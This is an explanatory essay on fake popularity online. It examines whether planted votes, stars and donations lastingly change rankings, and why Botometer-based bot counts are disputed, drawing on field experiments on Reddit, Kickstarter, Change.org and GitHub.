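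Treating every influencer as average does not undo the deception, however. In Huang and Liu's model, a user follows an influencer when the user's taste for quality multiplied by the quality of the content exceeds the cost of following. Taste is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose good and poor influencers are equally common, with qualities of 0.8 and 0.4, and following costs 0.2. If uninformed users could tell them apart, 75% would follow the good one and 50% the poor one. When they can't, they expect a quality of 0.6, and 67% follow each. Because of the fakes, the poor influencer gains a sixth of the uninformed users and the good one loses a twelfth. Total following rises, which helps explain why Huang and Liu find that a platform interested only in profit would make no effort against fakes.

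Users also have to be suspicious in the first place. An essay in the anthropology magazine Sapiens compares the blue ticks that Twitter and Instagram users can buy to a company painting the word "integrity" around its offices. It argues that most employees see through the slogan, but social media users are not yet as sceptical of the ticks. Van de Rijt did not tell his participants that the early votes were invented, so his result does not depend on suspicion. Suspicion also does not stop a ranking formula from counting bought votes as real, so a sceptical reader still finds the post at the top of the page.

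### Where correction should fail

Van de Rijt expects correction to fail when something other than copying keeps people from the less popular option:

- People may never come across it, because news coverage, conversation and social networks mostly pass on what is already popular.
- Others may punish those who choose it.
- The popular option may be worth more because others have chosen it, as with a technology that improves as more people adopt it, or a bank run, in which it pays to withdraw money if everyone else is doing so.

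He tested the effect of hidden options in an extra condition of his own experiment, with 550 people and the same false lead. This time the options on offer were those that two randomly drawn earlier choosers had picked. If both had picked A, the software recorded another vote for A without asking anyone. If s is the share of earlier choices that went to A, and p is the chance that a person who sees both options picks A, then

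chance that the next vote goes to A = s² + 2s(1 − s)p

The chance that the next vote goes to A is at least as large as s, A's share of earlier votes, whenever p, the share of people who pick A when they have a choice, is at least one half. In the election question p was 53.6%, and in the green ideas question it was 55.1%. Van de Rijt reports lock-in on A in both. In the other five questions p was below half, so the false lead should fade, but very slowly. For houseware, p was 42%, so when A has 93% of earlier votes, the next vote still goes to A 92% of the time. When everyone saw both options, only about half of the first 100 people chose A.

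Penalties for dissent and the benefit of sharing what others know are probably minor influences on ranked feeds. Votes are usually anonymous, so an unpopular vote brings no penalty, though a dissenting comment may attract enough downvotes to push it far down the ranking. A hashtag or a joke is more useful when others know it, but most posts are as useful to a reader whether or not anyone else has seen them. Hidden options are a much more serious concern.

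Van de Rijt argues that a ranked list gives popular items only a modest advantage, because people can scroll down, and an item just below another gets almost as much attention and can overtake it. This was the case in the experimental music market, where all 48 songs were on one page. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, found that download counts and screen position affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Because listeners judged the songs for themselves, good songs recovered as long as some people still tried them.

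On a large feed, most users no longer see a post once fake votes push it off a list such as Reddit's r/popular. The average post there lasts only hours, so newer posts have replaced the whole page by the time a few hundred people might have corrected the count. A planted post can't stay at the top for long either. The more lasting harm is likely to fall on posts that nobody got to judge, and comparing the posts that did reach the top will not reveal it.

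Some evidence suggests that feeds do not hide quality altogether. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) cites a statistical analysis that found popularity on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum, reflected quality fairly well. But the analysis estimated quality with a regression rather than by comparison with a control group that saw no rankings. The 2022 paper adds that even an accurate popularity ranking concentrates attention on a few items at the top.

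Correction can also come too late to matter. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) models users who choose among competing channels according to quality, social influence and past popularity. If the channels have no quality of their own, one of them ends up with all the attention. If they all have some quality, no lead is permanent, but one channel can dominate for long periods when quality has little influence on users' choices. Someone observing such a market for a year might be unable to distinguish this from permanent lock-in. Van de Rijt himself allows that people who can manipulate counts may profit from a temporary shift. A manipulation campaign before an election, for instance, only needs its effect to last until the vote.

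His argument also assumes that later choosers have tastes of their own to rely on. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the music experiment with populations of language-model agents, which read the lyrics of new songs and chose which to recommend. Human choices had moved closer to unaided taste in 15 of the 16 original runs. The agents' choices did not consistently do so, though Hashemi and colleagues note that they might have in longer runs.

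## The view that bot counts cannot be trusted

To find out whether fake popularity lasts on a real platform, researchers first need to know which accounts are fake, and many have used software to identify them. Critics say the software mistakes so many ordinary people for bots that studies relying on it provide little evidence of how common bots are or what they do. Published estimates do vary widely. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) cites estimates of the share of bots in health discussions from 0.86% to 45%.

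### How an account gets its score

Most of the disputed studies used Botometer, a bot detector that Indiana University runs. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) described the tool under its original name. The detector opened to the public in May 2014 and handled more than a million requests in under two years.

Botometer's makers start with accounts that human reviewers have already labelled as bots or non-bots. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation that used the tool in 2018, put the number of these accounts at more than 30,000. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that by 2019 the collection held 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as people. Caverlee's team collected the largest group of bots using decoy accounts in Twitter's early years. Gallwitz and Kreil object that the team's study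 called these accounts "content polluters" and did not claim that software ran them.

Botometer then computes more than a thousand features for each account. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter during the pandemic, sorts them into six groups: the account's profile, its friends, its wider network, and the timing, language and emotion of its posts. Typical features are the account's age, how often it tweets and how many followers its contacts have.

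A random forest turns the features into a score. It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an account and classifies it as a bot or not. Training chooses the tests so that these classifications match the labels as closely as possible. The score rises with the number of trees that classify the account as a bot, and runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 5 on the tool's website. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) describes the fourth version, which combines several classifiers that each specialise in one type of bot.

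A high Botometer score means that an account resembles accounts labelled as bots. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that software runs the account, because that chance also depends on how common bots are. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the ordinary score assumes that about half of all accounts are bots. Botometer's "complete automation probability" assumes 15%. Gallwitz and Kreil add that the 15% came from an earlier version's results, which nobody had checked by hand.

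### Where researchers draw the line

Counting bots with Botometer requires choosing a score above which an account counts as a bot, and researchers choose different ones. Pew Research Center's *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5* uses 0.43 (2.15 on the five-point scale) because of its accuracy on 206 accounts coded by a third party. The most common choice is 0.5 (2.5 points). Keller and Klinger, who studied the followers of German political parties, used 0.76 (3.8 points). Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, notes that there is no official threshold, but that researchers usually treat a score of 0.8 (4 points) as confidently bot-like.

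The share of accounts counted as bots depends on the threshold. In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil scored 521,991 followers of the German parties. With a threshold of 2.5 points, 67% counted as bots, and with 3.8 points, 51.8% did. Keller and Klinger had reported 9.9% for the 2017 election campaign, also with 3.8 points. A fivefold rise in twenty months is hard to believe, so the tool had probably changed how it scored accounts of this kind.

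Gallwitz and Kreil call the procedure circular. A lower threshold counts more accounts as bots, so researchers can choose one that gives the result they expect. The default threshold has the same problem because it is based on an assumption about how common bots are, which is what the researchers are trying to measure.

Nobody can now settle the matter by rerunning Botometer. The tool depended on Twitter's data, and as the company tightened access in 2023, daily checks by the public fell from about 520 in June to zero by early July. It returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which supplies past scores. Reddit has also restricted free access to its data, and Meta has closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow Facebook and Instagram. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but the programmes set up since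 then offer much less than researchers had before.

### Why a good detector can give a bad count

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, and 500 of them, or 5%, are bots. A detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people would flag 450 bots and 950 people, so only 32% of the 1,400 flagged accounts would be bots. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report a bot share of 14%, almost three times the true figure. If half the accounts were bots, the same detector would flag 4,500 bots and 500 people, and 90% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

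A correction exists, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. The flagged accounts consist of the bots that the detector catches and the people it flags by mistake:

flagged share = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%, which is correct. But the formula needs both error rates, and when bots are rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. In the table, the flagged share stays at 14% and the detection rate at 90%.

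| Assumed false-alarm rate | Resulting bot share |
|---|---|
| 6% | 9.5% |
| 8% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 2.6% |
| 14% | 0% |

The detection rate matters less here. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the bot share only from 5% to 5.7%.

Researchers rarely know how often a bot detector mistakes humans for bots, because the rate differs from one group of people to the next. Gallwitz and Kreil ran the detector Botometer on accounts known to belong to humans. In May 2019 it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It had flagged 47% of the US Congress in April 2018, but only 0.4% a year later. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's developers had added the politicians to the training data as examples of humans in between. Botometer also missed 60.7% of the self-declared bots on Botwiki, a site that collects them.

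The remedy is to measure the error rates on the accounts under study. The Botometer team's guide, *Social Bots* (2023), recommends that researchers who need high accuracy label a batch of accounts from their target setting and train a classifier on it, though it adds that this is often not feasible. Labelling enough accounts to estimate a rate of a few per cent precisely takes a lot of work, and the labellers can be wrong too.

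### Tests against known and hand-checked accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured Botometer's errors on 4,134 accounts that should have been fairly easy to classify. The accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that mostly declared themselves as bots, and a set that Botometer's makers had labelled. A script collected each account's score daily for three months in 2019.

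They first computed the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives 0.5. Botometer reached 0.85 on all the accounts, 0.93 on US politicians and bots, and 0.76 on German politicians and German-language bots. The AUC doesn't depend on the share of accounts that are bots, so they resampled the accounts to make 15% of them bots and applied the score threshold of 0.76.

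At this strict threshold, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged were people, and it missed about 80% of the bots. In a population of 10,000 with 1,500 bots, it would flag about 300 bots and 210 people, suggesting a bot share of 5% when the true share is 15%. A strict threshold can therefore make bots look rarer than they are, while a loose one can make them look more common. With German politicians as the human accounts, 76% of the flagged accounts were people. Results also varied by day, with 27% of the declared bots scoring above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

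Errors of this kind also distort comparisons between bots and people. Suppose that, in the population with 5% bots, each bot shares ten false stories a week and each person shares one. The 1,400 accounts flagged as bots would average about 3.9 stories and the rest about 1.05, so bots would seem to share less than four times as many as people when they actually share ten times as many. If the wrongly flagged people were unusually active, a study could instead overstate bot activity by attributing those people's shares to bots.

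Gallwitz and Kreil point out that known politicians and declared bots may be unlike the accounts in a typical study, so they also examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in practice. They took every 2,500th account from a list of 270,572 flagged followers of German parties, 109 in all, then read each account's posts and looked for unusual timing. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years. Several had shared a score from a mobile game.

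They then obtained the list of 197,971 flagged accounts from a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 121 they could examine, 116 were people with no sign of automation. These people included a paediatrician, a former director at the World Health Organization and several medical researchers. At least two accounts were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal that mentioned vaccinations and sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies of pandemic tweets in which other researchers checked Botometer's results by hand.

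| Source of the flagged accounts | Flagged accounts checked | Bots found |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Tweets about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Tweets about masks | 29 | 0 |
| Tweets about Covid-19 vaccines | 68 | 1 |

The five bots in the vaccine sample had nothing to do with campaigning against vaccines. One posted job openings in science.

When bots are scarce, even a detector with a low error rate can produce these results, because the people it wrongly flags can outnumber the bots it catches. In the vaccine study, Botometer flagged fewer than 4% of about five million accounts, so even if all the flagged accounts were people, its false-alarm rate was lower than the 10% in the worked example.

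Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or about 7,300, had been bots, a sample of 109 would still have contained none about one time in twenty. They also didn't check any of the accounts that Botometer had rated as human. They do show that the published figure of 83,000 bots had no sound basis.

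### Benchmarks that one question can solve

Developers usually report much better results than these. For example, *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* gives an AUC of 0.99 for the fourth version of Botometer. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) asked whether such scores reflect real skill at detecting bots. They trained decision trees with at most four levels of questions on the labelled benchmark datasets that developers use for testing.

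On one of the most widely used datasets, a single yes-or-no question classified 98% of the accounts correctly. One that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier natural-disaster project that had contacted people after they used that word. On the data from Caverlee's decoy accounts, two successive questions classified 91% correctly, with the account's creation date as an important clue. Twitter probably removed spammers quickly, so few of those the decoys caught were more than a month old when collection began. On a third dataset, checking for a verified badge classified 82% correctly, five percentage points below the best published model. The dataset's makers had automatically labelled every verified account as human.

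Rules like these do not work on other accounts. To see whether more data would help, Hays and colleagues trained a larger model on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people that a model classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.50.

| Dataset | Short tree, trained and tested on this dataset | Larger model, trained on the others |
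|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| twibot-2020 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| stock-2018 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The last two datasets look like exceptions, but they share accounts and come from the same research group. On the rest, training on other datasets helped the model little. A developer's detection rate on a benchmark is therefore a poor input to the correction formula for a different set of accounts.

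### The reply from bot researchers

Cresci, Yang and colleagues, some of whom helped build Botometer, answered both critiques in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023, revised July 2025). They argue that the critics often test a detector against a definition it wasn't designed for. Cresci and colleagues count any wholly or partly automated account as a social bot, while Gallwitz and Kreil look for accounts that pretend to be human in order to manipulate opinion. A detector that flags a news agency's automatic feed is therefore correct by Cresci and colleagues' definition but raises a false alarm by Gallwitz and Kreil's.

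They also object that public figures, whose accounts often have professional staff, don't represent ordinary users, and that Gallwitz and Kreil left out suspended accounts or treated them as human. Both objections have some merit. Eleven of the 132 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil drew from the vaccine list had disappeared, and accounts that Twitter removes are more likely than most to be bots. But even if all eleven were bots, only 16 of the 132 would have been automated. Broadening the definition to include partly automated accounts doesn't justify the count either, since an account that tweeted once in 2017 and then stopped is not partly automated.

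Cresci and colleagues object that it is unfair to compare a rule fitted to one dataset with a detector meant for every kind of bot. Hays and colleagues had already said that their rules were no use as detectors and served only to expose quirks in the data. Cresci and colleagues reply that the quirks are unavoidable. Each botnet is a group of bots that one operator creates for one purpose, so it has its own peculiarities, and nobody can draw a random sample from accounts whose operators are hiding. This is a good defence of the people who collected the data, but it also means that nobody knows how many bots a detector misses in undiscovered botnets.

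The best argument for bot research is that it has exposed real operations. Platforms have removed accounts that researchers identified, and in 2014, after earlier studies of bots, the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about stock manipulation through social media. Critics who tested one tool cannot dismiss the whole field, because it also includes methods that look for groups of accounts acting alike. But Cresci and colleagues acknowledge that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and that researchers have hardly begun to measure what bots achieve.

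The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Identifying a particular network is a different task from estimating how many bots a platform has, and it doesn't depend on the base rate of bots if investigators verify each account. The studies of Team Jorge's avatars and of Turkey's fake trends worked outwards from known operations. Both sides recommend checking a sample of flagged accounts by hand, and Cresci and colleagues also recommend reporting results for several thresholds.

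### A newer detector and the same arithmetic

Language models have made the text of posts a weaker clue to whether an account is a bot, since an operator can now have every post rewritten to sound human. In June 2026, *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested how well bots can be detected without text. The data were 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One model used 24 features such as the account's age, its posting rate and its ratio of friends to followers. Another used 12 features drawn from the account's biography and one of its posts.

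The account-history model had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for the text model. Adding text to the account history raised the AUC only to 0.981. Katyal then altered the bots' posts to match human habits in links, hashtags and capital letters, and the text model's AUC on the test accounts fell from 0.842 to 0.785. Replacing the bots' text features with human values lowered it to 0.466, worse than guessing. The account-history model was unaffected because it doesn't use the text.

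The gap between the models is large, but the dataset makes the better one look stronger than it is. The data date from 2017–18, and reviewers labelled the accounts by looking at their profiles. Of the human accounts, 46% had a verified badge, which was one of the features. In the broad sample of Twitter users that Elmas collected for comparison, 0.35% had one. Katyal used no real language-model text and had no labelled outside dataset to test on.

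Even if the results carried over perfectly, many flagged accounts would be human when bots are rare. Katyal's model wrongly flagged 3.4% of people and missed 11.8% of bots. Among 10,000 accounts with 500 bots, it would flag about 441 bots and 323 people, so more than four in ten of the flagged accounts would be human.

### What the public believes

In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 964 people what percentage of social media accounts were bots. The average answer was 31.9%. The participants then judged whether each of 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, was a bot, without learning whether they were right. Afterwards, their average estimate rose to 37.8%. They also rated the influence of bots on other people higher than on themselves, at 3.1 versus 2.0 on a five-point scale.

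Yan and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how common bots are. They compared people's guesses with Twitter's figure of 5%, Elon Musk's claim of 20% and a scholarly estimate of 9–15%, which comes from the line of research that Gallwitz and Kreil attack. The average guess exceeds all three, so the conclusion is probably right, but the size of the error is uncertain. The rise in estimates after the task is weaker evidence of bias, because there was no control group and people who had just seen a set of profiles that was half bots had some reason to raise their estimates.

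Elmas, who also led the study of Turkey's fake trends, used Botometer's logs to study which accounts people suspect of being bots. The logs from September 2020 to June 2023 contain about 1.2 million checks that seem to come from individuals rather than scripts. The median score of the accounts they checked was 0.35, and only 16.5% scored 0.8 or more. The typical checked account was almost twice as old as the average Twitter user's and had nearly four times as many followers. Political, promotional and cryptocurrency accounts were over-represented. Accounts with automatic name-and-digits handles, which many people associate with bots, were hardly more common among those checked than on Twitter as a whole.

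Elmas still concludes that suspicion tracks real signs of automation. The evidence is better for accounts that at least five people checked on the same day. Their median score was 0.63, and Twitter had suspended 22.3% of them by August 2026, against an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. Unlike the scores, the suspensions do not come from the disputed tool. However, platforms suspend accounts for many reasons, and Musk's account had the most checkers in one day, 217.

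Mistaking real people for bots also distorts perceived consensus, because it makes real support look fake. An October 2026 article in the Ukrainian outlet Texty, *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), discussed an unconfirmed story that Russian bots had gone silent after Ukrainian strikes on data centres. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said the story appealed to people partly because it is comforting to believe that one's political opponents are not real people.

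### What the platforms report

Platforms see data that outsiders lack, such as how and where an account logs in. In its quarterly enforcement reports, Meta has estimated that fake accounts make up roughly 3% to 5% of Facebook's monthly active users in recent years. Twitter told investors in 2021 that up to 5% of its accounts might be false or spam. Both figures are less than a sixth of the 31.9% that participants in the Indiana study guessed on average, and well below many academic estimates.

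The companies' figures are also open to doubt, because outsiders can't check the methods and platforms have a reason to prefer low bot counts when advertisers pay to reach real people. Musk had the opposite motive when he cited a high number while trying to abandon his purchase of Twitter.

The figures also measure different things. A platform counts an avatar as fake even if a person writes all its posts, but has no reason to count an openly automated weather feed. A bot detector looks for automation, so it should flag the weather feed but may well not flag the avatar. An estimate of 4% fake accounts and an estimate of 15% automated accounts could therefore both be correct for the same platform.

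## Do fake votes, stars and reviews change final rankings?

Researchers who plant fake votes know which votes are fake, so they do not need a bot detector. If they also pick at random which posts or products get the votes, any later difference between the boosted items and the rest comes from either the boost or chance. Teams have run such experiments since the 1990s on software, songs, comments and crowdfunding projects. Their results look inconsistent, partly because some teams stopped counting after four days and others after five months.

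### A music chart turned upside down

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts came closest to testing lock-in directly, using an artificial music market described in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). The 12,207 participants could listen to, rate and download any of 48 songs that were new to them. Some participants saw no download counts, and their choices showed which songs people liked unaided. The others saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

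After a start-up period, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking in two copies of the market by swapping the songs' download counts. The most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later visitors added real downloads to these false counts.

Salganik and Watts tracked the recovery with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one exactly reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with the old order rose from −1 to about 0 by the end of the trial, so the ranking was no longer reversed but had not returned to its old order. The top song recovered, but Salganik and Watts projected that the second song would finish 20th or 23rd instead of 5th. Total downloads also fell, probably because visitors tried the top-listed songs first and found fewer that they wanted to keep.

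Salganik and Watts concluded that the false popularity of most songs became real over time, although the very best songs escaped this effect. Van de Rijt reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. He looked at the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped places. In 20 of them, the song that lost its place was also the one people preferred when they saw no counts. The false lead shrank in all 20 pairs, in both markets, and in most pairs visitors downloaded the better song more often. The best song had the hardest climb because it started at the bottom of a list that visitors had to scroll. Among the second half of visitors, it got 75 downloads to the worst song's 74 in one market, and 99 to 58 in the other.

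Both readings fit the data because Van de Rijt checks which song in a swapped pair finishes ahead, while Salganik and Watts check how far a song finishes below the place it would otherwise have had. Suppose the song ranked second before the swap finishes 20th and the song it swapped with finishes 30th. Van de Rijt counts this pair as corrected, but Salganik and Watts count it as lasting damage. Van de Rijt's test uses 20 of the 1,128 possible pairs in a 48-song chart, including the most unequal ones, which are the easiest to correct.

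Neither side knows where the market would have ended. Van de Rijt shows that the false leads were still shrinking when the trial stopped, but he accepts that some might have stopped shrinking before the better song got ahead. Salganik and Watts show that the inversion did a lot of damage while the trial lasted, but 20th and 23rd place are projections from a chart that was still changing. Van de Rijt's seven-question experiment ran until the counts settled, but its participants chose between only two options, which is much easier than finding one good song among 48.

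A second check comes from an earlier version of the music market, which Salganik, Peter Dodds and Watts ran in 2006 with true download counts. Eight copies of the market started from zero, so lucky early downloads took the place of a planted lead. Van de Rijt split each copy's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlated each half with people's unaided preferences. The table shows the average correlations over the eight copies, next to the one he would expect in the later half if visitors had ignored the counts.

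| Version of the market | Earlier half | Later half | Expected without influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs sorted by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Van de Rijt describes the correction as close to complete, which is true of the first version. In the second, where the list was sorted by popularity, a gap of 0.09 remained, and one of the eight copies drifted further from people's preferences, from 0.52 to 0.46. Ranking by popularity, as on a bestseller chart or a Reddit page, therefore seems to slow correction down.

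Van de Rijt also explains the poor start by a lack of guidance. Early visitors sampled a few of the 48 unknown songs and often missed the best ones, while later visitors used the counts to decide what to try. Honest counts therefore helped people find good songs, and planted counts interfere with that.

### One vote at random

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single fake vote on comments at an unnamed news-aggregation site. Over five months, they randomly started each of 101,281 comments with an extra upvote, an extra downvote or no extra vote. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that a fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. It also raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average and its chance of a very high rating by 30%.

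Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some readers added downvotes, but others upvoted the comment to correct what they saw as an injustice. The two responses cancelled out in the long run, according to *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013). Watts, commenting on the study, suggested that the difference would make sense if people on this site tended to be positive anyway.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor also asked whether the fake votes had changed people's judgements or only who voted. Because they observed the same users repeatedly, they could compare how the same group voted on boosted and ordinary comments. The fake votes drew more people into voting, but the mix of voters was not noticeably more positive, and some groups upvoted in a larger proportion of cases than usual. Taylor concludes that changed opinions explain at least part of the effect. These are opinions about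 whether a comment deserves an upvote, which can differ from views on the issue under discussion.

Fake upvotes attracted real ones under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT, general news or "fun", and there is no settled explanation for the difference.

Aral reported in MIT Sloan Management Review (2014) that the bias persisted over five months. Van de Rijt's self-correction mechanism has little chance to work here, because readers are not choosing between two rival comments, and nobody arrives to correct the score once a discussion goes quiet. A 25% gain is enough to reorder comments of similar merit. For example, a comment that would have finished on 8 points finishes on 10 on average, above another on 9. The gain is much less likely to keep a poor comment above a good one.

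Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, tried the same thing on Reddit, where a vote changed a post's position as well as its visible score. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a delay of up to an hour. They recorded the scores of all 93,019 posts four days later and subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups. These scores were close to final, because Reddit's ranking formula had moved almost every post out of sight by then.

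The fake upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average, and the fake downvote lowered it by 5.15%. But the median final score stayed at 2 points with the fake upvote and fell to 1 with the fake downvote. The gains from the upvote were concentrated among the highest-scoring posts. Posts that received it were 7.9% more likely to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. If one post in 1,000 would normally reach 2,000 points, the fake upvote would raise that to about one in 800. Such posts are so rare that the 24.6% figure is probably based on only a few.

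Glenski and colleagues were surprised that it hardly mattered whether the fake vote came immediately or an hour later. Reddit's ranking formula may explain this. Whenever it arrived, a second vote raised a post as much as being almost four hours newer, and most posts never got more than two votes. The fake vote also carried unusual weight because so few people vote. Glenski and colleagues estimate that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view, so one fake vote would count as much as the opinions of about 400 visitors.

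Some communities responded more than others. Among the top 500, fake upvotes had a significant effect in 22% and fake downvotes in 21.6%, but only 5.4% responded to both. About 4.8% would respond to both by chance if the two responses were independent, so communities that responded to fake upvotes were hardly more likely than others to respond to fake downvotes. The number of posts a community received explained almost none of the variation between communities.

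Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added a parallel experiment on 96,486 Reddit comments and found nearly the reverse of what Muchnik's team had found. A fake upvote did not clearly raise the average score, but a fake downvote cut it by 37.4% and cut the chance of a very high score by 46.6%.

Differences in what readers could see probably explain much of this. On the site Muchnik's team used, votes did not affect the order of comments, so later readers still saw comments with a fake downvote and could offset it. By default, Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments in a discussion, and Glenski and Weninger think one downvote may have been enough to push a comment out of view in a long discussion. People cannot correct the score of a comment they never see, which is the exception van de Rijt found when he hid the less popular option in his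 experiment. Glenski and Weninger did not record each comment's position on the page, so they could not check this explanation.

### More than one vote, and real money

Operators seldom cast only one vote. Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating visibility of political and apolitical threads on Reddit via score boosting*, studied how larger batches of votes affect a discussion's visibility.

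Vice's *Researchers apologize for gaming Reddit with fake accounts* describes another study, paid for by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. Using fake accounts, the researchers easily got posts to the front page of r/netsec, a community about network security. They had less success on r/worldnews, where many more people vote, but they could still push posts down, for example from 70 points to 30. Fake votes are a smaller share of the total in a busy community. As in the comment experiment, pushing posts down was easier than pushing them up.

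Van de Rijt led an earlier set of experiments, *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014), that used real money. His team donated to 100 of 200 new projects without backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, according to SUNY, the university system where he then worked. Of the projects that received this first donation, 70% later received one from someone else, compared with 39% of the rest, according to *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*, a blog post about the study.

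The team also varied the number of initial donations. Projects that started with four went on to receive 8.16 times as many donations as projects that started with none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects that started with one, and that second difference could have been due to chance. Most of the effect therefore came from the first donation. Still, the boosted projects were no more likely to reach their funding goals. More than half of the unaided projects received no further donations, so even an eightfold increase was too small for a project that needs hundreds of backers.

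In his 2019 reanalysis, van de Rijt used these figures as evidence of self-correction. He paired a project that had four donations with a project that had one, so the first started with 80% of the pair's total. It then received 66% of the pair's later donations, so its share was shrinking. This fits his theory only loosely, because a donor can back both projects or neither. His comparison with unaided projects is weaker still. A project with four donations against none starts with a 100% share, so a single later donation to the other project would count as correction, and the boosted project's 89% had to count as correction too.

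The same team gave fake positive ratings to product reviews on Epinions, a consumer review site. Reviews given four fake ratings later gained 1.19 times as many positive ratings as reviews given none, and 0.91 times as many as reviews given one.

In the petition experiments, which come closest to political opinion, the effects were small. In the 2014 study, adding signatures had no significant effect on the rate at which people signed 200 petitions on Change.org. *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports a second test, with 400 petitions that differed only in controlled ways and a wider range of added signatures. Signing rose steadily with the number of added signatures, but not by much. Helen Margetts's team had found something similar in 2011, when they showed people petitions with different numbers of signatures. When a petition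 had more than a million signatures, 67% of people signed it, compared with 62% when it had fewer than 100.

### Bought stars and scripted downloads

On GitHub, where programmers publish code, users can "star" a project, and many developers look at the number of stars when they choose software. Vendors sell stars for as little as $0.10 each. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of one another. They found 18,617 projects that appeared to have run fake-star campaigns. By January 2025, about 90% of these had disappeared from the site, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars, which is good evidence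 that the search mostly identified real campaigns.

Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Only 78 of the repositories appeared on GitHub's trending page, according to records that cover only five programming languages. Of the 738 published software packages that He and colleagues could link to these repositories, 70% had no other package relying on them.

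He and colleagues tested whether fake stars attract real ones in repositories that lasted longer. Their regression predicts how many real stars a repository gains in a month from the real and fake stars it gained earlier. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and 0.04% fewer from then on. The association for real stars was about five times as strong at first and stayed positive.

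If a repository gains 40 real stars a month and its owner buys enough fake stars to double its total number of fake stars, these estimates suggest it would gain about two extra real stars in the first month and one in the second, then lose slightly more than one in every later month. By the fifth month, the owner would have fewer real stars than if they had bought nothing.

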